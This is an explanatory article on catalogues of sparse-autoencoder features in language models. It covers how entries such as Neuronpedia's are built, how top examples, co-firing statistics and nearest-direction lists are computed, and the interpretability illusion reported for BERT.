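# Feature encyclopedias: explaining a neural network's learned features by their strongest examples, co-firing features and nearest directions

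## What is a feature catalogue, and what does an entry contain?

A feature catalogue is a collection of pages, or entries, one for each feature that researchers have extracted from a neural network. A feature is a recurring pattern in the network's internal numbers. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, text in Arabic script or the closing brackets of a computer program. An entry collects evidence about what its feature stands for: the texts in which the pattern is strongest, the words it makes the network more likely to produce and the features most similar to it. It usually includes a short description too. Researchers rarely use the name "feature encyclopedia", although it fits, and instead speak of feature dashboards (usually meaning single entries), feature browsers and atlases.

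The best-known catalogues cover language models, the systems behind chatbots. They exist because a simpler idea, a page for every neuron, works badly.

### Why not catalogue the neurons?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. It does this in layers, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In one part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), each number in the list is the output of one neuron. Between layers the model carries a running total called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds to. The MLP's list and the residual stream can each be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, so we can talk about directions in that space.

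A catalogue of neurons would not be enough, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a tiny 512-neuron model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

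The usual explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent each of several thousand concepts with its own direction, with a little overlap between them. The overlap causes little interference as long as few of the concepts occur at once, and most concepts are rare enough for this to hold. Hardly any text, for example, contains both Arabic script and a DNA sequence. Each neuron is then part of many directions and responds to some degree to all of them.

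Superposition is a hypothesis about real models, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it only the likely cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without it. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and text comes in four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the usual measure of bad prediction, is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two candidates left and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. Because of this argument and failed attempts to train models whose neurons each respond to one thing, the team left the model as it was and decomposed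 its activations afterwards.

Some neurons do have a single clear meaning, though. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported such neurons in full language models, alongside clear cases of superposition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features, and introduced a method for tracing a model's computations using neurons alone. The case for using features instead of neurons is therefore weaker than it looked in 2023, at least for tracing computations.

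### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The standard tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. The version below follows *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024.

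Let x be the activation vector for one token, with D numbers, and let F be the number of features in the dictionary, normally much larger than D. The encoder, which is the SAE's first layer, computes an activation for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, a vector of D learned numbers. The dot product eᵢ · x is large when x has a large component in that direction. ReLU turns negative results into zero, and the feature fires on a token when fᵢ(x) is above zero. The learned number bᵢ changes how large the dot product must be for the feature to fire.

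The decoder, the second layer, then rebuilds the activation vector:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector, c is a learned constant vector, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. Each feature adds its direction to the sum in proportion to its activation, so features that do not fire add nothing.

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

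L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² penalizes inaccurate copies. The sum penalizes activity, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time, and λ sets the strength of that penalty (Templeton and colleagues chose 5). The sum includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise training could shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to compensate, which would leave x̂ the same and make the penalty almost vanish. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues report fᵢ(x) multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖ as the feature's activation.

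Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for their 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the entries may leave out up to about a third of what was in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 22 million entries in a full catalogue would have no examples from that sample.

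Neel Nanda explains in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) that a feature needs two directions, one for the encoder to detect the feature and one for the decoder to represent what it contributes. The two directions are the same only if all features are at right angles to each other, which superposition rules out.

A two-dimensional example shows how a feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ. Suppose feature 1 has decoder direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8), and measuring along (1, 0) would wrongly find feature 1 at strength 0.6. An encoder direction of (1, −0.75) for feature 1 avoids this error, since its dot product is 0 with feature 2's decoder direction and still 1 with feature 1's. But it no longer points the same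 way as (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them, called their cosine similarity, is 0.8. In Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, excluding a large group of features that almost never fired.

### An entry on San Francisco

The public website Neuronpedia uses what is now the common format for entries. Entry 4187 in one of its dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, is a good example because it is slightly less simple than it looks.

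According to Neuronpedia, the dictionary has 16,384 features and covers the residual stream after layer 24, close to the model's output. It belongs to Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Instead of a ReLU it uses a JumpReLU, which also sets positive values below a learned threshold to zero. The examples come from 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens, taken from a version of the Pile, a large public text collection. Everything in the entry is relative to that corpus, so a feature that responded only to something missing from those excerpts would have no examples on its page.

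The entry begins with three descriptions written by language models. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to the city of San Francisco", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "Followed by location names", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "San Francisco, Jose, Juan, Diego". The Gemini descriptions fit a feature that fires on the word "San" in place names, whichever city follows, rather than one that represents San Francisco. The method may explain part of the disagreement, since one of Neuronpedia's recipes gives the describing model both the text around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Neuronpedia warns that automatic descriptions are often inaccurate. Some entries have no description. A page for the larger Neuronpedia collection on Gemma 3 27B reads "No Explanations Found", although the corpus behind it is about twenty times bigger.

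Most readers look first at the top examples, which are short excerpts from the corpus where the feature's activation is highest. Each token is coloured to show how strongly the feature fired on it. In the 2024 catalogue for Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature's examples contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in excerpt after excerpt. Another feature in the same catalogue takes more interpretation. Its examples include a rail bridge that every train has to cross, the tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, and an aqueduct near Wrexham, and Templeton and colleagues call it "Transit infrastructure". On Neuronpedia, a reader who doubts a label can test it by typing any text into a box on the page, which runs the model on that text, according to the site's guide, *SAE Features*.

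Activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. For the San Francisco entry it is 0.087%, or about 4,100 tokens in a corpus of 4.7 million. An average of 73 of the dictionary's 16,384 features are active on each token (the 73 is given in the dictionary's name), so the average feature fires on 0.45% of tokens, about five times as often as this one. Density counts weak and strong activations equally. The activation histogram groups the tokens on which the feature fires by activation strength and shows how many fall in each band. This distinguishes a feature with a few strong activations and thousands of weak ones from a feature that fires only at full strength.

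The entry next lists the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities, and the feature's decoder direction pushes these scores up or down. For feature 4187, " Francisco" has the largest increase, +0.60, followed closely by "ctum" and " Diego", with " Franciscan" a little lower. The top ten also includes "serif", "Disk" and "born". On the negative side, "ViewFeatures" has −0.64, a slightly larger effect than that on " Francisco", and the German word "Verfahrens" has −0.60. Most of both lists looks like noise. Bricken and colleagues suspected that such stray weights are interference from other features in superposition, which the model would remove if it had more capacity.

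In the Neuronpedia entry for a cat feature in layer 12 of the same model, all ten promoted tokens are forms of "cat" or the word "feline", with weights from 1.47 to 1.94, and no suppressed token has a weight below −0.73. Here the description, "references to cats", and the output tokens support each other, and the noise is easy to recognize.

The last field, "Top Features by Cosine Similarity", lists the features in the same dictionary whose directions make the smallest angles with this one's. It is the natural place to look for a second feature on the same subject. Some older pages also compare the feature with the individual coordinates of the activation vector. On a Neuronpedia page for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the largest coordinate makes up only 0.5% of the feature's direction, so no single coordinate can stand in for the feature. A reader might study this page for a long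 time and learn little, unlike the page about cats. Its feature fires on 2.8% of tokens, its description is "phrases related to technical descriptions or explanations", and it promotes "enhagen", " corrid", "coin" and " shenan".

Lists of co-firing features, which are active on the same tokens or in the same stretch of text, are much rarer than lists of neighbours. The standard Neuronpedia page has none. The closest substitutes start from a text rather than a feature. Bricken and colleagues published a separate view of 25 texts that shows every feature active on each token. The software library sae-vis, which Callum McDougall announced in *sae vis announcement post 1*, can rank the features that score highest on a prompt the user chooses. Both views can show that two features fired together in one place, but not how often they do so across a whole corpus, which readers need to know to tell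 a real association from a coincidence.

### From image patches to Neuronpedia

The practice of showing a unit's strongest inputs is older than SAEs. The lecture notes *Sparse Autoencoders* trace it to work on individual neurons, which researchers described by finding the examples that activated them most. For a vision network, these examples are images or patches cut from them. InceptionV1 was the main subject of this work. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), the researchers who tried to reverse engineer that network neuron by neuron knew at the time that polysemantic neurons were an obstacle, and SAEs later offered a way around it.

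The present format dates from October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published the features of 90 dictionaries online. Each page showed examples from across the feature's activation range and the feature's effects on the output, including how the model's predictions changed when the researchers removed the feature. They also drew a two-dimensional map that placed similar features near each other. The feature browser for Claude 3 Sonnet followed in May 2024. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* criticized the browser for sampling examples from evenly spaced bands of activation strength without giving the share of activations in each band, so readers could not tell whether a band held half of all activations or a fraction of a percent.

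McDougall made sae-vis so that people outside Anthropic could produce pages like these, and *sae vis announcement post 1* lists Neuronpedia among the tool's users. Other groups have laid out the same material differently. Apollo Research's *dashboard feature 447*, for example, shows the feature's activation and its contributions to the output for each token of a text.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a site where volunteers explained neurons, and switched it to SAE features in 2024. It now offers search across 50 million features and other vectors, and more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and related data. The 50 million figure is best read as a minimum, because it was already on the site in December 2025 and the site has added collections since. The models covered range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.3 70B and include recent ones such as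 Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. By comparison, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet alone had 34 million features, including dead ones.

Neuronpedia now hosts more than SAE features. It has a circuit tracer, which draws the chain of features leading from a prompt to an answer, and HeadVis, a browser for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Visitors can use natural language autoencoders, which translate activations directly into text, and two more tools from outside researchers, the Jacobian Lens and the Assistant Axis. They can also steer a model by raising or lowering a feature while the model writes. Programmers can access all of this through an API.

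### When a feature fires, and what it does

The top examples, density and histogram in an entry describe the inputs on which a feature fires, while the promoted and suppressed tokens show how the feature affects the output when it fires. Readers can easily confuse the two because the description at the top of the page covers both with a single phrase.

A feature can fire on one kind of text and promote another. In the Neuronpedia entry for a feature in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, a language model described the feature as "JavaScript code blocks", but eight of the ten tokens that the feature promotes are closing braces or combinations that contain one, such as "};" and "})". The description and the tokens are consistent, since code blocks have to end, but someone who increased this feature's activation to get JavaScript might well get punctuation. The San Francisco feature is similar, if the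 reading above is right. It fires on "San" and pushes the model towards "Francisco".

The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. What the model then does with that addition depends on all the later layers, and the loss L has no term for them, so a feature's downstream effects may not match what its examples suggest. Bricken and colleagues therefore made it one condition of a good dictionary that people can interpret when each feature is active, and a separate condition that they can interpret its downstream effects consistently with the first interpretation. They tested both conditions on their Arabic-script feature. They checked what kind of text it fired on, then set it to zero while the model ran, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Because the SAE had learned from activations alone,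 this result was evidence about the model beyond what the examples showed.

Their model had a single layer, so a feature's path to the output was short and nearly linear. In a model with dozens of layers, a list of promoted tokens covers only the direct path and can miss how later layers use the feature. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model, which a standard entry doesn't include, predict whether it will steer behaviour.

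## How are the three lists computed?

The lists of top examples and co-firing features come from running a corpus through the model and recording which features fire on which tokens. The list of nearest directions comes from the SAE's learned weights alone.

### Top examples

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the corpus into texts, run the model on each, and take the activation vector of every token at the chosen layer.
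2. Apply the SAE's encoder to each vector, which gives an activation fᵢ(x) for every feature i.
3. For each feature, keep a running list of the k highest activations so far and where they occurred. When a higher one turns up, drop the lowest.
4. At the end of the corpus, cut out a window of text around each of the k positions.

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched 88.7 million sentences from the Pile, or 2.28 billion tokens, for each feature's strongest examples. They first removed duplicates and the shortest and longest 5% of sentences. They then ranked sentences by the feature's highest activation on any one token, so that each sentence could appear only once in a feature's list, and kept the top 1,000. From these they drew 5, 15 or 50 at random to show to the language model that writes the description. Sampling from the top 1,000 instead of taking the first few makes it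 less likely that a handful of unusually high activations will dominate the examples.

The same k covers a much larger share of a rare feature's activity than of a common one's. A feature as common as the San Francisco one (0.087% of tokens) would fire about 2 million times in that corpus, so 1,000 sentences would show only its very strongest activations. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would fire about 230 times, so its list would include every case, even the weak ones. Neuronpedia's entries for one dictionary of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, draw on a much smaller sample of 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or 3.1 million tokens, and a feature that rare would most likely never fire in them.

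Catalogues that also show weaker activations must sort the activations into bands and sample from each. Templeton and colleagues used examples that activate a feature "to varying extents" and treated inactivity as the default, which needs no explanation. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) takes 40 examples from different quantiles of a feature's activations. Each quantile band holds the same number of activations, unlike the evenly spaced bands in the browser for Claude 3 Sonnet.

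It also matters whether the bands cover only the texts on which the feature fires. To test descriptions, Puri and colleagues sampled sentences from four percentile ranges: 0 to 50, 50 to 75, 75 to 95 and 95 to 100. These ranges appear to cover all sentences, including those on which the feature doesn't fire. The sentences average about 25 tokens, so a feature that fires on 0.087% of tokens fires in at most 2.2% of sentences, and in none from the lower three ranges. The sample therefore provides plenty of counterexamples for testing a description, but very little information about weak activations.

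The length of the texts in step 1 limits what a feature can respond to, because its activation depends only on the current token and those before it in the same text. In a 128-token text, for example, a feature can't respond to a cue from 500 tokens earlier. The window in step 4 limits only what the reader sees. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses 32-token windows, which suit most features but probably not those that are active over longer contexts. Text after the peak can't have caused the activation, but it is worth including because it shows what came next, which would help a reader understand a feature that fires on "San".

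Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran GPT-2 small on only the last few tokens of each text and compared the activation vectors with those from the full text. Three tokens were generally enough for a good approximation, even in late layers. However, a minority of the features in layer 8 responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that these features had more interesting meanings than the rest. Short contexts may therefore work for most of a catalogue but fail on many of the entries that people most want to read. The share of such features could well be higher in a stronger model, since GPT-2 small is weak by current standards.

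### Co-firing features

To find co-firing features, a researcher chooses a unit of text (a token, a sentence, a block of 256 tokens) and decides whether each feature is on or off in each unit. Let N be the number of units, nᵢ the number in which feature i is on, and nᵢⱼ the number in which features i and j are both on. Ranking by nᵢⱼ alone would fill every list with features that are on almost everywhere, so the count needs normalising. Three measures are common.

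Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the joint count with nᵢnⱼ/N, the count to expect if the two features were independent:

PMI = log₂( N nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ nⱼ) )

A PMI of 0 means that the features fire together as often as chance predicts, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. The Jaccard index is the share of units with at least one of the features that have both:

J = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ)

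The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 if the features are always on together, 0 if they are independent and negative if they avoid each other:

φ = (N nᵢⱼ − nᵢ nⱼ) / √( nᵢ (N − nᵢ) nⱼ (N − nⱼ) )

Suppose that in 1,000 tokens feature A fires on 40, feature B fires on 50, and both fire on 20. If they were independent, they would be expected to fire together on 40 × 50 / 1,000 = 2 tokens. They fire together ten times as often as that, so the PMI is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. At least one of the two fires on 70 tokens, so the Jaccard index is 20/70 = 0.29. Phi is 18,000/42,708 = 0.42. Another feature, E, fires on 30 tokens and never with A. The table also includes two features that each fire once, on the same token.

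| Pair | Joint firings | Expected by chance | PMI (bits) | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 2 | 3.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| A and E | 0 | 1.2 | −∞ | 0 | −0.04 |
| Two features that fire once | 1 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 1 | 1 |

The pair that fires once gets the best score on every measure, but the score is based on only one token. Such pairs are common in large dictionaries. If 1,000 features each fired once, at random, in these 1,000 tokens, they would form 499,500 pairs, and about 500 of those pairs would fire together by chance. A usable list therefore needs a minimum number of joint firings or a significance test. The −∞ for A and E is also weak evidence that they exclude each other, because two independent features with the same frequencies would never fire together in about 29% of samples this size.

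*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) catalogues the features of two single-cell models, one of which, Geneformer, takes a cell's genes as its tokens. Kendiukhov computed the PMI of every pair of features over 4,056,351 tokens and kept the pairs that passed a significance test (p < 0.001 against randomly permuted data). A dictionary of 4,608 features has 10.6 million pairs, so about 10,600 would pass by chance if each pair were tested separately. In the first layer about 446,000 passed, far more than chance would explain.

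*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a ranking without a significance test. It uses the full mutual information between two features, which adds up all four combinations of on and off:

MI = Σ p(a,b) log( p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) )

Here a and b each take the values 0 and 1. Dividing by √(HᵢHⱼ), where H is the entropy of each feature's on-off pattern, puts the result between 0 and 1. A and B score 0.20. The method keeps the top 1% of pairs, then groups features with an algorithm that finds densely connected communities. A fixed percentage is convenient, but it will produce a graph even from pure noise. Full mutual information also has no sign, so firing together less often than chance raises the score just as firing together more often does. The pair that fires once still scores 1.

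The best measure depends on what the list is for. Suppose a San Francisco feature fires only where a California feature does, and the California feature fires ten times as often. Their Jaccard index is only 0.1. Jaccard is therefore good for finding duplicates but poor for finding general and specific versions of a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats pairs with a Jaccard index above 0.5 as potentially redundant. The overlap coefficient, which divides nᵢⱼ by the smaller of the two features' counts, gives the California pair a score of 1. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) divided the joint count by the count of one chosen feature and kept links above 0.1. This score depends on which feature is chosen, so it is 0.5 from A to B and 0.4 from B to A.

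In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tried five measures on a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and preferred phi, because groups of features built with it best matched the features' directions. One alternative was the simple matching coefficient, the share of units in which both features are on or both are off. In the worked example, it is 0.95 for A and B and almost as high, 0.93, for A and E, which never fire together, because it mostly counts tokens on which neither feature fires. *MetaSAEs* (2026) averages the absolute value of phi over pairs of features to measure how much a dictionary's features overlap in use.

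The meaning of a co-firing list depends on the unit of text used for counting. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", a feature for the word "San" and a feature for bridges may fire in the same sentence without ever firing on the same token. Li and colleagues counted two features as co-firing if both fired anywhere in the same 256-token block, which picks up features that share a topic. Kendiukhov counted per token, so both features had to respond to the same gene in the same cell. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) starts with sentences, then uses them to determine which features are present in each paragraph, subchapter and chapter of a textbook.

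Longer units also make every feature look more common. A feature that fires on one token in 1,000, with its firings spread at random, is present in 23% of 256-token blocks. Its PMI with any other feature can reach 9.97 bits when the unit is a token, but only 2.15 bits when it is a block. A real feature's firings cluster in texts on its subject, so the actual drop is smaller, but scores from catalogues with different units are still not comparable.

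A second choice is how strongly a feature must fire to count as on. Li and colleagues required an activation above 1 instead of above 0. If A fired only weakly on the 20 tokens it shares with B, a cutoff that removed those firings would remove the association. Activations also differ in scale between features, so one cutoff may remove most of one feature's firings and hardly any of another's. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* avoids this with a separate threshold for each feature.

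Kendiukhov's SAEs keep only the 32 strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. If 40 features respond to a token, the eight weakest are set to zero, even if one of them would have been kept at the same strength on a token with fewer strong features. Weak but persistent features will therefore be missing from many of the lists where they belong. The fixed limit also lowers co-firing scores slightly, because one feature in the top 32 can displace another.

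Multiplying two features' activations on each text and adding up the products measures co-firing without a cutoff. Strong joint firings count for more than weak ones, but features with large typical activations will dominate unless someone rescales the activations first. O'Neill and colleagues computed a matrix of these sums alongside their counts, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses one to measure how varied a dictionary's combinations of features are.

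None of these measures can tell whether two features are directly related or merely share a third companion. A feature for semicolons and one for variable names will co-fire in blocks of text because both are common in code. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) applies the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to this problem. Each feature gets a value sᵢ of +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off, and the model assigns each pattern of values a probability:

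p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the link between two features after taking all the others into account. It is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. In principle, Jᵢⱼ is a better measure of association than PMI, Jaccard or phi, but it requires fitting a number for every pair at once, while those three need only counts.

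### Nearest directions

For the third list, the usual method takes each pair of decoder directions and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The nearest-direction list contains the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to the given feature's direction. Suppose that in a three-dimensional space A has direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), B has (0, 0.6, 0.8) and E has (0.6, 0.8, 0). All three have length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product, which is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for A and E, and 0.36 for A and B. E is A's nearest neighbour even though the two never fire together, while B is much further away even though it fires on half of A's tokens. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" could behave like A and E, since a model treats the two words almost alike but no token can be both.

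The nearest-direction list uses decoder directions because two features with similar decoder directions contribute nearly the same thing to the rebuilt vector when they fire. Encoder directions also have to screen out other features, which can reverse the comparison. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but the encoder directions that tell the two features apart, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), have a cosine of −0.6. A list built from encoder directions would put these two related features at opposite ends. Such a strong reversal is rare in real encoders, partly because the learned number bᵢ can also filter out weak interference.

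Nanda's replication of the work by Bricken and colleagues contains a more extreme case. About 60% of its 16,384 features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and 97.5% of those had an encoder direction whose cosine similarity with the group's average was above 0.95. Their decoder directions varied widely. In a list based on encoders, each of these features would have thousands of near-identical neighbours. Nanda tried to find out what the shared direction meant but failed.

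The other argument for decoder directions is that comparing them takes less computation. Bricken and colleagues had matched features by comparing their activations, which requires running a corpus through the model. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found that the cosine between decoder directions agreed closely with that measure for similar features and took much less computation. This is consistent with the case of A and E, because they were comparing dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same activations. A near-identical direction in another dictionary is often the same feature learned again, so it fires on the same tokens. Within one dictionary, an SAE gains little from learning a feature twice, so a close neighbour is more likely to be an alternative, such as Tuesday for Monday.

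Bussmann and Leask counted two features as similar if their cosine was above 0.7, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. It corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, halfway between the same direction and a right angle. Much lower cosines can still be far above chance, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has mean 0 and variance 1/d. With d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, so a cosine of 0.36, which would be unremarkable in three dimensions, would be 23 standard deviations from zero.

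A catalogue lists the nearest of many features, so the relevant baseline is the highest cosine among F random directions. The chance that one random direction exceeds a cosine of t is roughly exp(−d t²/2). Multiplying by F gives the expected number that exceed it, and setting this to 1 gives

t ≈ √( 2 ln F / d )

For a dictionary of 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary mentioned earlier, this is √(2 × 11.78 / 4,096), or about 0.08 (0.07 with a finer approximation). A nearest neighbour therefore needs a similarity well above 0.08, such as 0.3, to be evidence of a relationship.

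Bussmann and Leask describe a feature that fires on "make sure" in a dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 small. Its nearest match in a dictionary of 768 features is a feature for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine of 0.35, followed by one for "surely" and "no doubt" at 0.30. Bussmann and Leask classify "make sure" as a new feature that the smaller dictionary lacks. But the formula above gives a chance baseline of 0.13 for 768 directions in 768 dimensions, so the resemblance to "surely" is probably real, though the two features are far from identical.

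Random directions are a lenient baseline, because decoder directions don't spread evenly over the space. Li and colleagues found that those of Gemma 2 2B vary much more along some axes than others, which raises the cosines to expect between unrelated features. A commenter on Nanda's post found that cosines between the more frequent features had a variance of 0.002, four times the 0.0005 expected for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. If the uneven spread caused all of the excess, the baseline would double. Some of the excess must come from related features, so the right baseline is somewhere between the random one and twice that. Averages over a whole dictionary are less useful than either baseline, because they would hide a few very close neighbours. In Kendiukhov's Geneformer dictionaries, the mean absolute cosine was between 0.033 and 0.040, not far above the 0.024 of random directions.

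### Storage and running time

Most of the computing time goes into running the model over the corpus. Puri and colleagues needed 524 hours on A100 graphics processors to collect top examples for a Gemma 2 2B SAE with 16,384 features, and 622 hours for one with 65,536. Four times as many features took 19% longer, so at their assumed price of $1 an hour, the cost per 1,000 features fell from $32 to $9.50. Collecting examples for all 239,616 of the model's neurons took 185 hours, or 77 cents per 1,000 neurons. They attribute the lower cost for neurons to their code, which collected examples for the neurons in every layer in one pass but handled only one SAE at a time.

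These runs processed about 4.4 million tokens per hour for the smaller dictionary. At that speed, processing the 4.7 million tokens used for the San Francisco entry would take a little over an hour. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a similar speed for transcoders, 24 million tokens in about 5 hours on one A100. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

Storage is manageable because most feature activations are zero. *Circuit Insights* reports about 12 GB per layer for 16,000 features over those 24 million tokens. Storing the zeros too, at four bytes per number, would take about 1.6 TB. Storing only the top examples takes less space, since step 3 keeps only k entries per feature. With k = 1,000 and 12 bytes per entry, a dictionary of 131,072 features needs about 1.6 GB, however long the corpus is. The model's own activation vectors contain few zeros and take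 much more space. Kendiukhov stored 336 GB of them for the 18 layers of Geneformer, from only 4 million tokens.

The number of co-firing counts grows with the square of the dictionary's size. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, which fit in about half a gigabyte, but one of 131,072 has 8.6 billion and needs 34 GB. The 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would form about 580 trillion pairs. Most pairs never fire together and need no storage, but reliable counts for the rare pairs that do require a long corpus. The number of cosines grows at the same rate, but a modern graphics processor can compute them for 131,072 features in seconds and keep only the few nearest neighbours of each. This difference in effort may be one reason co-firing lists are so rare.

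## What do a feature's strongest examples show, and what do they hide?

Anyone who sees "Golden Gate Bridge" in twenty excerpts will conclude that the feature stands for the bridge. That conclusion assumes that the excerpts don't share the phrase by chance, and that the feature fires because of the phrase itself rather than something that accompanies it in this corpus. It also assumes that the weaker activations, which the reader hasn't seen, follow the same pattern.

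Chance is easy to rule out when the shared pattern is as specific as a bridge's name, but harder when readers will accept any pattern. Suppose a reader can recognise 1,000 different properties, each present in 1% of sentences, and accepts any property shared by at least three sentences out of ten. The probability that a given property appears in at least three of ten random sentences is about 1 in 9,000. With 1,000 properties, the reader will find a pattern in about 11% of random sets of ten.

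### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The best-known test of this inference predates SAE catalogues. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT places a special token at the start of every sentence, and they used that token's 768 activations to represent the sentence. For each neuron, they ranked the sentences of four corpora by activation. The corpora were questions from Quora, two collections from Wikipedia, and novels, and together they held 624,712 sentences.

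Neuron 221's top-ranked sentences changed with the corpus. In the Quora corpus, they asked what particular songs mean, including one by Eric Clapton, and someone who saw only those might have called it a song-title neuron. In one of the Wikipedia corpora, they began with dates and reported events such as Everton's talks about a new stadium in 2006 and an RAF pilot's ramming of a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

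To find out how common this was, annotators judged sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether its sentences ranked highest for a neuron, ranked highest along a random direction, or were drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14% of 29 randomly drawn sets. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

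These samples are small, and the counts for the separate corpora add up to the same totals, so the study may have covered fewer than 25 different neurons. The gap between neurons and random draws is still too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of roughly 61% to 91% for neurons and 6% to 31% for random draws. The equally high figure for random directions matters more for catalogues, because if an arbitrary direction usually produces a readable top ten, a readable top ten is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

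Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes: each corpus covers only a small part of language, BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, and annotators see patterns that may not be there.

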